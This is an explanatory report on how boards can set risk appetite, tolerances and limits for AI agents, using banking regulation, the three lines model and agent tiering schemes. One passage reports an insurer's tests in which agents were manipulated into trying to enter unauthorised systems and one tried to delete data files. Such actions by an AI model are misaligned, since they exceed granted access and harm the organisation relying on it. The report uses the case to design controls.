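# Setting risk tolerances for AI agents inside organisations

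## What risk appetite, limits and agent autonomy mean

Risk appetite is the total level and types of risk that an organisation's board is willing to take in pursuit of its aims. The term is most common in banking, where supervisors pressed boards after the 2008 financial crisis to write down their risk appetite, divide it into limits for each part of the business, and name the people accountable when someone exceeds a limit. The written document is called a risk appetite statement. The statement, limits, reporting and assigned roles together form a risk appetite framework.

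Many kinds of organisations now run AI agents, which are software that pays invoices, changes code or deals with customers, sometimes with nobody checking each step. Much like banks, their boards have to decide how much harm they will accept from these systems and make sure someone notices in time when the agents are causing more.

### Why supervisors wanted the amount in writing

Before the 2008 banking crisis, some boards did not know what risks their banks were running. Much of the evidence comes from *Risk Management Lessons from the Global Banking Crisis of 2008* (2009), by the Senior Supervisors Group, then a forum of financial supervisors from seven countries. The group had asked twenty large financial firms to grade their own risk management against 188 recommendations and observations from recent studies. All twenty gave themselves full marks on governance policies and on roles and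 responsibilities.

The supervisors thought the grades were too generous, partly because some firms had taken full credit for improvements that were only planned or half finished. Most firms could show little evidence that their boards actively helped set risk appetite or knew how the firm's risks compared with it. Several admitted that the risks they took differed from those their boards thought they were taking. Risk appetite statements often left out how management would respond to a loss of capital or a breached limit. The supervisors did not validate the firms' submissions, so the exercise is better evidence of what firms could not demonstrate than of what their boards did. Still, firms that could not demonstrate board involvement to their own supervisors, months after the system nearly collapsed, probably had little of it.

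A year later the Senior Supervisors Group interviewed directors and executives at fourteen global institutions. Most had a risk appetite statement, though more than half said theirs had been in force for a year or less. No firm had every element that the supervisors considered better practice, according to the group's *Observations on Developments in Risk Appetite Frameworks and IT Infrastructure* (2010).

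The Senior Supervisors Group's evidence that the frameworks helped is anecdotal, though some of the anecdotes are telling. One firm required its board and senior management to understand every risk it ran, so it left a profitable line of business that it did not understand well. That line of business later caused heavy losses at other firms. At another firm, value-at-risk (an estimate of how much a portfolio could lose over a set period, at a stated level of confidence) exceeded its limit at the height of the crisis. The business asked for a higher limit, but the board's risk committee refused, and its chair spoke every week with the chief risk officer until the excess was gone. These anecdotes don't show how many firms with equally good statements fared badly. The group also warned that limits alone do not create enough accountability, and recommended that pay and promotion should also reward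 people who manage risk well.

In February 2013 the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulation among the G20 economies, published its *Thematic Review on Risk Governance*, for which national supervisors graded 36 banks and broker-dealers in seven areas. In defining the board's responsibilities, 78% of the firms met every criterion, and the reviewers considered this a comparatively easy change to make. Only 53% met every criterion for the risk management function, the staff who measure exposures and challenge the business.

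The reviewers also found that an effective risk appetite framework was still a challenge for most firms. One difficulty was that firms meant different things by "risk appetite", "risk capacity" and "risk limits". A supervisor could hardly compare two banks' risk appetites if one bank meant the most risk it could survive and the other meant the most it wanted to take. The review recommended common definitions, and the FSB published them that November.

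### Capacity, appetite, limits and profile

The FSB's *Principles for An Effective Risk Appetite Framework* (2013) define four quantities, each of which bounds or tests another.

**Risk capacity** is the most risk an institution can take on, given its present resources, before it breaches a constraint. For a bank, the constraints include the rules on capital and ready cash. The FSB also counts obligations to customers and shareholders, and the "operational environment", which covers technical infrastructure, expertise and the ability to manage risk. A bank with ample capital but only two employees who understand its derivatives therefore has less capacity for derivatives than its capital alone would allow. Similarly, a profitable company has less capacity for using AI agents than its finances alone would allow if nobody there can check the agents' work.

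**Risk appetite** is the aggregate level and types of risk the institution is willing to assume, within its risk capacity, to carry out its strategy. The institution chooses its appetite, whereas its capacity is a fact, though a hard one to establish. The FSB's reviewers wanted boards to set appetite below capacity to leave a buffer. The buffer matters because estimates of both are rough and conditions can worsen faster than a firm can shed risk.

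**Risk limits** are quantitative measures that allocate the risk appetite to business lines, legal entities, kinds of risk and concentrations, such as lending to a single industry. The FSB wants limits to be measurable and based on forward-looking assumptions, so that they reflect what could happen as well as what has already happened. It also advises against copying a competitor's limits or simply adopting the regulatory maximum.

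**Risk profile** is an assessment of the firm's actual exposures at one point in time. It results from thousands of decisions across the firm rather than being set directly. Management compares it with the limits, the appetite and the capacity to check whether the firm is taking the amount of risk the board intended.

A firm's risk capacity caps its appetite, its appetite caps the limits taken together, and each limit caps what one part of the business may do. The firm also has to add up its exposures and check the total against its appetite, which is harder than it sounds because risks interact. If ten trading desks all hold much the same bet, the firm can exceed its appetite even though every desk stays within its limit. The FSB tells institutions to allow for such correlations when they set limits, and this advice is quite relevant to an organisation running many copies of one AI model.

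A breach is any crossing of a limit, whether or not harm follows. One business unit can breach its limit while the firm as a whole remains within its risk appetite and well below its capacity. This early warning is much of the reason for having limits. In all the firms in the 2013 review, the risk function monitored limits and escalated concerns, and the business had to explain breaches. Some firms let a business line depart from its limit as long as the firm stayed within its overall appetite, while others allowed no departure.

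The FSB deliberately left "tolerance" out of the four terms. It explained in a footnote that authors use "risk appetite", "risk tolerance" and "risk limits" with slightly different meanings, so for clarity it kept only appetite and limits. In 2010 the Basel Committee, which writes international standards for banks, had made boards responsible for overseeing their bank's "risk tolerance/appetite", which left it unclear whether the two words meant the same thing.

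The term *risk tolerance* is still useful. "We have a low appetite for operational losses" is too vague to enforce, and "this agent may not send a payment above a set amount" is too narrow for a board to debate. Here, risk tolerance sits between the two and means the measurable amount of one kind of harm that the board will accept, such as dollars lost to a given type of error in a year or the number of customer records exposed. A limit then applies part of a tolerance to one team, agent or kind of action. This differs from the FSB's wording more than from its approach, since the FSB already expects a risk appetite statement to give a maximum level for each material risk.

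### The three lines

People who gain from taking a risk are poor judges of how much to take. Banks and many other organisations therefore divide risk management among the business, an independent risk function and internal audit, an arrangement known as the three lines. The usual description comes from the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA).

In the IIA's 2020 version of the model, the business (the first line) provides products and services to customers and manages the risks of doing so. The risk function (the second line) supplies expertise, monitors what the business does and challenges it. Compliance and information security staff often belong to this line too. Internal audit (the third line) gives the board independent assurance that the arrangement works. The board oversees all three lines and sets the organisation's risk appetite.

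Under the model, business managers still own their risks when the organisation has a risk department. The manager who runs payments, for example, owns the risk of wrong payments. The risk function is only partly independent. It can report straight to the board, and the law may require this in regulated banks, but its work remains part of management's responsibilities. Internal audit is more independent because it makes no management decisions and does not vouch for activities it has recently run itself.

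The IIA replaced the 2020 paper on 8 July 2026, according to its *Statements of Position* page. Mims (2026) reports in an advisory firm's summary, *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model*, that the new version keeps the core structure and expands on accountability, independence and coordination.

The FSB assigns specific duties for limits. Heads of business lines monitor their own limits and promptly report breaches to the chief risk officer. The chief risk officer approves the limits with the chief executive and chief financial officer, and monitors them independently of the business. The chief risk officer also reports any breach that threatens the firm's overall risk appetite to the board and chief executive. Internal audit checks whether people are identifying, escalating and reporting breaches.

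The same division of responsibilities applies to an agent that pays invoices. The payments department uses the agent and owns the risk. A risk team outside the department monitors whether the agent stays within its limits, and auditors later check whether the record of breaches is complete. The agent is a tool of the payments department rather than part of any of the three lines, and the department's managers cannot pass their responsibility to it.

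### Agents, autonomy and access

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions through tools, such as running code or sending payments, in pursuit of a goal. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a study that the Australian government commissioned from Gradient Institute, describe how the current kind works. A large language model receives a task and produces a plan for making progress on it. Surrounding software turns the model's output into an action, for example a database query. The outcome goes back to the model as new input, and the cycle repeats. (By "plan" they mean output that people would associate with planning if a person had produced it; they make no claim about understanding or intent.)

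A system is an agent in this sense if it acts repeatedly, using the result of each step to choose the next. For example, an agent might read a supplier's email, look up the order, find that the amounts differ, search for a credit note and then send the corrected payment. A chatbot that drafts one reply to the supplier and stops is not an agent. Because each of an agent's steps depends on the outcome of the previous one, nobody can list in advance everything it will do, which is the main reason for setting external bounds on it.

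Reid and colleagues also distinguish capability, which is success at a task under given conditions, from reliability, which is success on every repetition. They add that language models can be unreliable in ways that people are not, for instance when small changes in the wording of an instruction affect the result. Reliability usually matters more to a board setting tolerances, because the board can infer little from an impressive demonstration about the error rate over a year of routine work.

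How much harm an agent could do depends on its autonomy and its access. **Autonomy** is how much the agent does without a person's approval or review. **Access** is the data, systems, money and permissions it can reach. In the design that Reid and colleagues describe, these are largely separate settings. The software that runs the cycle can include checkpoints where the agent waits for a person's approval, and these govern autonomy. Additional software connects the model to particular tools and services, which determines much of its access. An engineer can change the checkpoints and the tools independently.

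A law firm might have an agent that can read every client file and prepare transfers from any client account, but needs a partner's approval to send them. This agent has wide access and little autonomy. Its safety depends heavily on whether the partner reads each transfer before approving it. Approval covers only the transfers, so the agent can read confidential files without anyone approving each one.

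An agent can have almost complete autonomy but very little access. One example is an agent that sorts the messages in a single shared mailbox into folders all night, with no one reviewing the results. It cannot reply, delete anything or open another system. Its mistakes may go unnoticed for days, and a misfiled message could matter if it contained a deadline, but the agent cannot transfer money.

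Ranking agents by autonomy alone would put the mailbox agent above the law firm's agent, which is the wrong order for judging how much loss each could cause. Security specialists also separate autonomy from access. OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*, an entry in a non-profit security organisation's list of weaknesses in language-model software, gives excessive permissions and excessive autonomy as separate root causes of damaging actions. It adds excessive functionality, roughly meaning tools that the job does not need, which counts as access in the sense used here. On 1 May 2026 six cybersecurity agencies from five countries, including the American agency CISA, issued joint guidance on adopting agents (CISA, 2026). According to TechInformed, the agencies warned organisations against giving agents broad access and advised starting with low-risk tasks before expanding autonomy.

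### An invented company

In a fictional example, a company's board accepts at most $2 million a year in losses from agent errors, and at most $500,000 from any one event. The company's payments agent pays 1,000 invoices in an eight-hour day, averaging $4,000 each. The company also runs 40 coding agents, which write and change its software.

Both of the board's figures are risk tolerances, because each puts a measurable cap on one kind of harm, money lost through agents' errors. The company's risk capacity is a separate figure that depends on its cash, debts and obligations to customers, and it should be well above $2 million. The board's figures are not limits either, because the board has not yet assigned any part of the money to a particular agent, team or kind of action. A payments manager who knows only the $500,000 figure cannot tell how large an invoice the agent may pay unsupervised,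 or how quickly someone must stop it if it starts paying the wrong people.

The company needs both figures because many small mistakes could use up the $2 million without any single event coming near $500,000, and one large loss could exceed the event tolerance in a year with no other losses.

The payments agent is the easier of the two to bring under these tolerances, because every action it takes has a dollar amount and a change to a program does not. A faulty change may cost nothing for months, or it may take down the ordering system on the busiest day of the year. The loss will then appear in the sales figures, where it may be hard to link to the code that caused it. The board has also set no tolerance for non-financial harms, such as the exposure of customers' data. The FSB expects a bank to set a limit that someone can assess, if only by judgement, even for a risk it cannot quantify,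 so difficulty of measurement would not excuse that gap.

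## Writing the board's statement on AI agents

The invented company's board has two figures, $2 million a year and $500,000 an event, but no statement yet. Before writing one, it has to decide whether to give agents their own tolerance or count the harm they do under its existing headings, such as payment errors, system outages and privacy. Financial regulators published advice on this in 2026, but they did not all favour the same option.

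### A tolerance of their own

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks in the United States, favours putting AI under the existing risk headings. On 4 November 2026 it issued a framework for its bank examiners through Bulletin 2026-54, *Super Intelligence* (2026), whose title is the term a recent executive order uses for AI. The OCC tells examiners not to treat AI as a separate category of risk, and says banks need not define a separate appetite for it. It reasons that AI introduces or changes risks within categories that banks already manage, such as operational, compliance and credit risk. A bank should therefore measure and control AI's contribution to each category, but the OCC does not require it to add those contributions up.

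A bank may still set a separate appetite for agents. In the framework's governance section, the OCC writes that the board and senior management "may establish" one, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026). The framework creates no enforceable requirements, according to the same summary, so a bank with no stated appetite for agents has broken no rule, though an examiner may well ask how the bank tracks the harm they cause.

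American banks also have separate guidance on model risk, the risk of relying on a faulty model, such as one that scores loan applicants. The OCC notes in the new framework that the version it issued in April 2026, Bulletin 2026-13, excludes generative and agentic models. So a bank may have much more detailed guidance for the model that scores an applicant than for the agent that then writes to the applicant. This leaves the board more to settle in its own statement.

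Singapore's central bank, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), asks more of boards. Tan (2026) reports in *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector* that MAS expects boards and senior management to set a clear risk appetite as part of overseeing AI. The guidelines, issued on 7 October 2026, apply to all financial institutions and all forms of AI, including agents, according to *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management* on Digital Policy Alert's regulatory tracker. The oversight requirements take effect in October 2027, and those on controls over the life of each AI system take effect a year later. MAS also plans to consult in 2027 on what further guidance would be useful for agents.

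The Singaporean draft was clearer about where the risk appetite should go. Firms would add an AI risk appetite and thresholds to their existing governance and risk frameworks, according to a summary by the compliance consultancy Waystone, *WCS Consultation MAS Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management* (2026). The draft also called on boards to challenge major AI decisions instead of rubber-stamping them, according to Fintech News Singapore's *Proposed Rules Show MAS Is Ready to End Unchecked AI Growth*.

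The June consultation version of the FSB's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) similarly advises boards to consider AI risks when they set the institution's overall appetite and tolerance, and suggests that they name any uses of AI they prohibit. The final report came out on 15 October. According to DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026), it has 12 voluntary practices, the first of which still ties AI to risk appetite, and the FSB added material on agents after the consultation. The law firm Orrick (2026) noted of the June version that the FSB did not develop the practices for the risks of the most advanced AI models, though the FSB thought some of them would help.

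The consultation report also defines risk tolerance, the term the FSB left out in 2013. In a footnote, the FSB describes it as the boundaries of specific risks that an institution "can take or withstand". "Withstand" is an unfortunate choice, because the amount a firm can withstand is its capacity. A board that borrows this definition should make clear that its figures are amounts it is willing to accept.

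The board has a good case for using only the existing headings. A duplicate payment costs the same whether a clerk or an agent made it, and the payments manager already answers for it. If agents have a separate tolerance, the manager may start to treat their errors as the AI team's problem. People may also argue about which losses count as the agents', for instance when an agent prepared a wrong payment and a clerk approved it.

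However, a board that looks only at losses under the existing headings can miss the total its agents cause. Suppose the invented company's yearly tolerances, whoever is at fault, are $3 million for payment errors, $4 million for outage losses and $2 million for customer compensation. In one year its agents cause $700,000 of payment errors, $900,000 of outage losses and $600,000 of compensation. The company may be within tolerance under every heading, yet its agents have cost it $2.2 million, which is more than the board meant to accept from them. This is most worrying if a single fault caused all the losses. Agents that share a model, an instruction or a system can fail together, which engineers call a common-cause failure, and a board that sees only separate headings could mistake it for three unrelated problems.

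The company can get most of the benefit of both approaches by recording each loss once, under the usual heading, and marking it if an agent prepared, approved or carried out the action, even if a person signed it off. The board can then compare the total of the marked losses with its $2 million. The payments manager still answers for payment errors, and nobody counts a loss twice. This is probably the best choice for a firm with agents in several departments, and it is compatible with the OCC's advice. A firm with a single agent would gain little from it, because the board could already learn the same thing from one department's figures.

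### What a usable statement contains

A board statement such as "We have a low appetite for risk from AI agents and will use them responsibly, with appropriate human oversight" is too vague for anyone to tell whether it has been breached. If a payments agent lost $300,000 in an afternoon, its manager could call the loss low for a company of that size, the finance director could call it high, and both views would be consistent with the statement.

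Boards will have to set their own figures. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an American government agency, defines risk tolerance in its voluntary *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023) as an organisation's readiness to bear risk to achieve its objectives. NIST expects organisations to determine and document their tolerances, but it prescribes none because the acceptable level depends on the use and will change over time. It does advise organisations to safely stop developing or using a system when severe harm is occurring or catastrophic risks are present. AI laboratories have published thresholds for their own models, but these mostly concern dangerous capabilities and would not help a company decide how many wrong payments to accept.

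The invented company's board could adopt a statement like this one:

> This statement covers every AI agent the company runs, including agents inside software it buys. Errors involving agents must not cost the company more than $2 million in a financial year or $500,000 in any one event, before insurance and recoveries. Errors with the same cause count as one event, however many agents make them. Agents must not expose the personal records of more than 200 customers in a year, and no failure involving an agent may prevent customers from placing orders for more than four hours. No agent may widen its own access, alter the record of its own actions, delete backups, or both change a supplier's bank details and pay that supplier. The figures in this statement still apply at year-end, when the number of invoices doubles, and if the supplier of a model changes or withdraws it without notice. They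 assume one payments agent that pays about $4 million a day, 40 coding agents, and staff on duty who can halt any of them. The board will review this statement by 30 June 2027, or sooner if any of these assumptions stops being true.

All the numbers are invented, and another board could reasonably choose very different ones. Whatever the numbers, someone with the company's records should be able to work out on any day whether the company is outside its tolerance.

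Much of the effort in writing the statement goes into specifying how to count losses. Suppose all 40 coding agents receive the same faulty instruction, and each causes a loss of $20,000. Under the rule about common causes, the company counts this as one $800,000 event, which the board needs to hear about, rather than 40 small events that each fall far below $500,000. The rule on recoveries matters for a similar reason. If the payments agent sends $300,000 to the wrong firm and the firm returns it two months later, the company was lucky, but the agent performed just as badly as if the money had been lost for good.

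Point 4 lists actions rather than amounts of harm. Outright prohibitions make most sense where an action would be hard to reverse or would disable the company's other safeguards. The FSB warns that an agent's unauthorised actions may be difficult or impossible to undo. According to DIGIT, the FSB's final report includes the case of a large life insurer that tested its agents. The insurer found that people could manipulate agents into trying to enter systems they had no permission to use, and one agent tried to delete data files. Engineers can use the board's list to see which actions the software has to block, since a written prohibition alone would not have stopped that agent.

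Prohibitions need to be specific enough for engineers to use. The FSB gives "fully automated decision-making in critical business areas" as an example of a prohibited use, but managers could disagree about whether paying a routine invoice is critical. Some institutions in the FSB's case studies let staff use only specified AI tools, and only through prescribed platforms, which is more practical because anyone can check whether a colleague has complied.

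For ordinary errors, such as wrong payments, the board has to choose a tolerance above zero or not use the agent. The company's agent makes about 250,000 payments a year, so even an excellent agent would probably breach a "zero tolerance" statement within weeks. After several breaches with no consequences, staff would learn to ignore the statement. Zero is a sensible figure for the actions in point 4, because software can block most of them.

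Point 5 includes the assumptions because the tolerances could become unrealistic without anyone changing them. If the agent went from 1,000 invoices a day to 3,000, the same error rate would produce three times the losses. Management might have been confident of keeping losses under $2 million at the old volume but not at the new one. Suppliers can also change the model an agent runs on without adequate notice, as the FSB points out. The error rate from the spring may then be a poor guide to the autumn.

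The statement covers stress conditions because the board could otherwise approve figures that hold only in a quiet month. At year-end, the payments agent handles twice as many invoices while the people who check its work are busy closing the accounts. If management doubts that losses would stay within tolerance in those weeks, it should tell the board before the board approves the statement. The board could then accept a higher figure, pay for more checkers, or have people handle the largest invoices until January.

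A review date is especially important for agents because the technology changes so quickly. The OCC expects to update its own framework regularly for this reason. The FSB wants boards to receive reports on failures and management's response to them, and to reassess their approach to AI regularly, including earlier decisions not to use it. Those decisions can become outdated as easily as approvals, for example if a bank that decided against using AI to detect fraud can no longer keep up with fraudsters.

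### Tolerances that need no probabilities

The four-hour limit on lost orders is modelled on what British regulators call an impact tolerance, the maximum tolerable level of disruption to an important business service. Firms measure it in time, and can add other measures such as the number of customers affected. The Financial Conduct Authority and the Bank of England's Prudential Regulation Authority published rules on impact tolerances in March 2021.

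To apply the rules, a firm first identifies the services whose failure could seriously harm customers, the financial system or the firm itself. It then sets an impact tolerance for each service and maps the people, technology and suppliers the service depends on. Finally, it tests whether it could stay within the tolerance in severe but plausible scenarios. British firms had until the end of March 2025 to show that they could stay within their tolerances.

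The firm does not have to estimate how likely the disruption is, because the regulators tell it to assume that the disruption has already happened. They accept that a firm in that position may well have exceeded its risk appetite. Impact tolerances are therefore useful for agents, whose probabilities of failure are often little more than guesses. The FSB notes that some of an agent's errors may appear only after it starts real work. A company with six months of records, during which its supplier changed the model twice, cannot say with much confidence how often a serious failure will occur, but it can find out fairly well how long customers will wait before they order from someone else.

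Impact tolerances have gaps, though. The ordering system could fail for three hours every Monday and stay within the four-hour tolerance, while the company lost customers every week. The annual cap on losses would cover this if the company could estimate the lost sales. A tolerance measured in hours also works badly when an agent keeps running but does the wrong thing. A payments agent could pay the wrong suppliers all night without interrupting the service. The company could count a service as disrupted whenever its results are unreliable, but it would then have to measure the disruption from when the errors began, not from when somebody noticed them, and that start time may be hard to establish.

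### Objections to risk appetite

In *The Risk Management of Nothing* (2009), Michael Power, a professor of accounting at the London School of Economics, argued that the prevailing idea of risk appetite was part of the intellectual failure behind the financial crisis. He criticised the company-wide risk management systems that had spread since the mid-1990s. Their designers imagined an organisation as something like a thermostat, with one risk appetite fixed in advance and controls that bring risk back to that level. In his view, people in an organisation work out what they will risk as they go along, through a process that involves values as much as measurements.

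Power also thought that the demands of auditing had distorted risk management. Managers had to prove that they followed a process, so they produced records that were easy to check but of little use for understanding the dangers they faced. A firm that looked only at its own risks would also miss those that came from its connections to other firms, which did enormous damage in 2008. Power concluded that such systems offered security only in some circumstances, and at worst only the illusion of security.

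The first criticism is a good argument against treating the board's figure as final, but a figure can also start the kind of discussion Power wanted. During the crisis, one firm exceeded its value-at-risk limit, which prompted weekly talks between the risk committee's chair and the chief risk officer, though this is a single anecdote.

The criticism of record-keeping may apply more strongly to agents than it did to banks. According to the FSB, an agent can take hundreds of intermediate steps towards a goal. Software can record all of them, so a company could easily have millions of lines of records and no one who knows whether its agents are safe. The specimen statement helps only partly, by listing a few totals for the company to calculate from those records. Somebody still has to look for errors that are not marked as errors in the records.

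Power's point about connections between firms is the hardest to answer. The company can treat the shared failures of its own agents as one event, but it cannot easily find out whether its bank and its largest supplier depend on the same model. The FSB also warns that institutions relying on common models may behave alike and worsen a market crisis. Power saw more promise in business continuity planning, in which managers imagine a disruption and trace what depends on what. The British rules on impact tolerances require something similar, at least within one firm and its suppliers.

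Norman Marks, a former chief audit executive who writes about risk management, raises more practical objections. He argues that a single amount of risk for a whole organisation is meaningless, because nobody can sensibly add the risk of an injury to the risk of a bad loan. He also doubts that a document the board approves once a year helps managers make everyday decisions. And he thinks the right amount of risk depends on what the organisation stands to gain, so a manager who only tries to stay under a limit may turn down risks worth taking.

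Setting separate tolerances for separate harms answers the first objection fairly well, since the specimen statement never adds exposed records to lost dollars. The second objection is correct about the statement taken alone. Managers need limits on particular agents and actions, and a statement that never leads to such limits has largely failed.

Marks's objection about gains is stronger, because a board that looks only at a ceiling on losses can't see what it gives up by keeping the ceiling low. Management can supply some of this information. It might report, for instance, that keeping losses under $1 million instead of $2 million would take five more reviewers, at $400,000 a year. The board could then decide whether avoiding up to $1 million of extra losses in a bad year is worth spending $400,000 every year, and it might reasonably decide that it isn't. The benefits of the agents are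 harder to measure. Even the large financial groups in the FSB's case studies, which had set concrete targets for their use of AI, admitted that they struggled to measure the value they got from it.

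## Sorting agents by consequence, autonomy and access

The board's statement covers every agent the company runs, so the company needs an inventory of its agents and what each can do. It also needs to group them into tiers according to the damage they could do, with the same amount of testing and supervision for every agent in a tier. Tiers mainly help the company focus its effort on the riskiest agents. A company that tested a mailbox-sorting agent as thoroughly as one that sends payments would waste much of its testers' time, and would probably test the payments agent less well.

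### The inventory

According to Morrison Foerster, the OCC suggests that a bank document each agent before it starts work and again after any material change. The record could cover what the agent is and is not designed to do, who or what may start it, which data and systems it may use, what actions it could take, and when a person must review its work or suspend it. The bank could also link the record to the agent's owner, the origin of its model, and plans for monitoring the agent and for continuing operations without it.

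For the invented company's payments agent, the entry might read:

> The payments agent pays supplier invoices that match an order. It must not add suppliers or change their bank details. It starts when an invoice reaches the accounts mailbox. It can read the mailbox, purchase orders, credit notes and the supplier database, and it can send payments from the main bank account. A clerk decides on any invoice that does not match its order. The agent runs on an outside company's model, which that company can update. If the agent stops, clerks pay the most urgent invoices by hand. The payments manager owns the agent.

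Whoever writes the entry has to check what the agent's login allows, not only what the agent has been instructed to do. If the bank login also permits changes to payees, the agent can make those changes despite the "must not" in the entry.

An inventory goes out of date quickly, because an employee can rewrite an agent's instructions in a minute and a supplier can change the model overnight. Nila Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026), in *Recursive Governance*, therefore propose that software maintain it. In their design for financial institutions, a program scans each agent's configuration files on a schedule and whenever someone edits them. It records the model and its version, the agent's tools, a digital fingerprint of its instructions, and the other agents it depends on, then calculates the agent's tier. An agent must pass the tests for its tier before it can run outside the development environment.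 If the fingerprint changes without approval, the software suspends the agent.

This would keep the inventory accurate but interrupt work. When a supplier releases a new version of a model, the design suspends every affected agent until it passes its tests again, with no waivers in the top two tiers. The invented company would have to pay 1,000 invoices a day by hand in the meantime. It could avoid some of this by testing the new version before switching to it, if the supplier kept the old one available. A scan also finds only agents whose configuration files the company holds. It would miss an agent inside purchased software, or one that an employee set up through a personal account, so someone still has to check the software contracts and login records.

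### The factors in the OCC's framework

Once the company knows what its agents can do, it can rank them. The OCC tells its examiners that a bank may classify its uses of AI by their potential consequences, how much agency the bank transfers to the system, and how closely people oversee it. Morrison Foerster's summary lists more specific factors: the consequence of the decision, reversibility, customer and financial impact, autonomy, data sensitivity, explainability, provenance, permission scope and interdependencies.

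The OCC calls its tiers illustrative and does not expect banks to assess themselves against the framework, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026). A company can therefore treat the factors as a list of things to find out about an agent.

Whether an agent's work is reversible depends on whether the company could undo the harm it caused. Engineers may call the work reversible because they can undo the action, even when the harm is permanent. A programmer can restore yesterday's version of the ordering software in minutes, but that will not bring back the customers who went elsewhere while it was down.

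Permission scope and data sensitivity describe an agent's access, which matters even if the agent can only read data. Explainability and provenance (where the model and its data came from) mostly affect how long it takes to work out what went wrong. A long investigation can be expensive if the agent has to stay off in the meantime, or if it keeps running because nobody is willing to turn it off.

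An agent's autonomy depends on what its reviewers can do in practice. The OCC distinguishes a human in the loop, who approves an action before it happens, from a human on the loop, who monitors the agent and has the authority and practical ability to intervene. The payments agent handles 1,000 invoices in eight hours, or one every 29 seconds. A single clerk with a cancel button would nominally be on the loop but would lack the practical ability to intervene, because they could not compare each invoice with its order in that time.

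Interdependence is the easiest factor to miss, because it does not show up when a reviewer assesses each agent separately. Suppose the company later used another agent to update its supplier database. That agent would never send money, but if it entered a wrong account number, the payments agent would pay the wrong firm. Unless someone checks bank details before each payment, the database agent belongs in at least the same tier as the payments agent.

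The OCC would leave technical sophistication out of the ranking. In its example, a simple agent that follows fixed rules and can initiate transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with internal drafts. A person has to read a bad memo and act on it before the bank loses anything, but the simple agent's mistakes move money directly. This matters for any company whose AI committee examines only the newest models, because a ten-year-old payment script may never have been reviewed.

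The example holds only if the drafting model can do nothing but draft. An advanced model with permissions it does not need may use them in ways its designers never considered, and its sophistication then adds to the risk. A model's advice can also do harm if people stop checking it.

### Permission as a separate decision from capability

Companies can easily let an agent do whatever it is able to do. Six employees of the oil company ExxonMobil, Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Capability from Permission*, make the two into separate decisions. They compare agents to employees, who may be perfectly able to do a task alone and still need approval for it. Their Allowed Autonomy Level has five steps:

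| Level | What the agent may do | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Carry out one bounded task when called | Do the work, using the agent as a tool |
| A2 | Advise, without acting | Decide and act |
| A3 | Carry out work with several steps | Supervise, and approve actions that they could not reverse or mitigate |
| A4 | Pursue a goal within fixed constraints, including through irreversible actions | Set the goal and constraints, and handle exceptions |
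| A5 | Make and carry out decisions within a policy | Set the policy |

A second scale, from C1 to C5, measures what the system can do. A C1 system recognises patterns when called, a C2 system reasons well enough to help people decide, and a C3 system plans and uses tools to finish a task that someone has defined. A C4 system can complete open-ended work given only a goal, and a C5 system could run a whole operation. Reviewers assess capability first, and the capability level caps the permission level, so a C3 system can have at most A3. If the risk is unacceptable at that level, they lower the permission until it is acceptable. If it is unacceptable even at A1, the team has to redesign the system.

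Evidence for the method comes from two systems in use at ExxonMobil. One finds and repairs gaps in drilling data. Each of its agents is rated C3, but together they can find a gap, diagnose the cause and start a repair, so Zheng and colleagues rate the whole system C4. ExxonMobil runs it at A3 because an unsupervised repair could corrupt other data that depends on it. The other system helps engineers who review about 20,000 oil-field reports a year. It is rated C3 but only gives advice (A2), because there is often no independent way to check its conclusions and installing the wrong equipment down a well cannot be undone.

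Both decisions seem sensible, but two examples chosen by the method's designers show only that ExxonMobil could apply it. Zheng and colleagues report no comparison of errors before and after, and they leave how much reviewers' judgements vary to future work. The most important step, deciding whether the risk is acceptable, relies on ExxonMobil's existing questionnaire. Another company would need its own tolerances to get much from the method.

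The levels also measure autonomy better than they measure harm. At A1, Zheng and colleagues expect a mistake to affect only one use of the agent, and expect the person who called the agent to correct the mistake directly. That works for a badly formatted table, but not if a clerk calls the agent to pay a single $400,000 invoice and the money goes to a fraudster.

Zheng and colleagues expect most real applications to stay between A1 and A3, and expect higher levels to need much stronger justification. The FSB found similar caution among banks in its June 2026 consultation report. Banks were quickly adopting AI in operations and risk management, but moving more slowly in customer-facing departments where AI would make core financial decisions, partly because they worried about explaining the results. The FSB was describing all kinds of AI, so this is only indirect evidence about agents.

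### Multiplying impact by autonomy

A company with hundreds of agents may want a formula instead of a discussion of each one. Nila Narayanan and Nagaraj offer this one:

R = 0.6 × (I × A) + 0.4 × T

I is the impact of a wrong output, scored from 1 for an agent that only retrieves information to 10 for one that can write directly to a trading system with no human confirmation. The business sets the impact score and the chief risk officer countersigns it. A is autonomy. At 1, a person approves every action; at 2, actions go ahead after a delay unless a person intervenes; at 3, a person reviews the logs daily; at 4, people see only exceptions; and at 5, nobody reviews individual actions.

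T is a score for the agent's tools, capped at 20. Each tool that reads internal data adds 0.5, each that reads external data adds 1, each that makes reversible changes adds 2.5, and each that makes irreversible changes adds 5. The highest possible R is 38. Agents with an R of at least 28.5 are in Tier 1, the riskiest. Those with an R of at least 15.2 but below 28.5 are in Tier 2, and the rest are in Tier 3.

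The formula can reverse the OCC's ranking of the simple payer and the sophisticated drafter. An agent that sends wire transfers, each of which a human can veto before a timer runs out, has an impact of 10 and an autonomy of 2, and its one irreversible tool adds 5. It scores 0.6 × 20 + 0.4 × 5 = 14, which is Tier 3. An agent that drafts recommendations, with nobody reviewing each draft, might have an impact of 5, an autonomy of 5 and one reversible tool. It scores 0.6 × 25 + 0.4 × 2.5 = 16, which is Tier 2. The wire-transfer agent would therefore get the lightest testing under the design, which is only a check on the distribution of its outputs, whereas Tier 1 agents must withstand attempts to hijack them through the text they read.

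The trouble comes from multiplying ordinal scales. Like places in a race, the numbers on an ordinal scale show the order of items but not how far apart they are. An agent with an autonomy score of 4 has less oversight than one with a score of 2, but multiplying the scores treats it as twice as dangerous, which nothing in the definitions supports.

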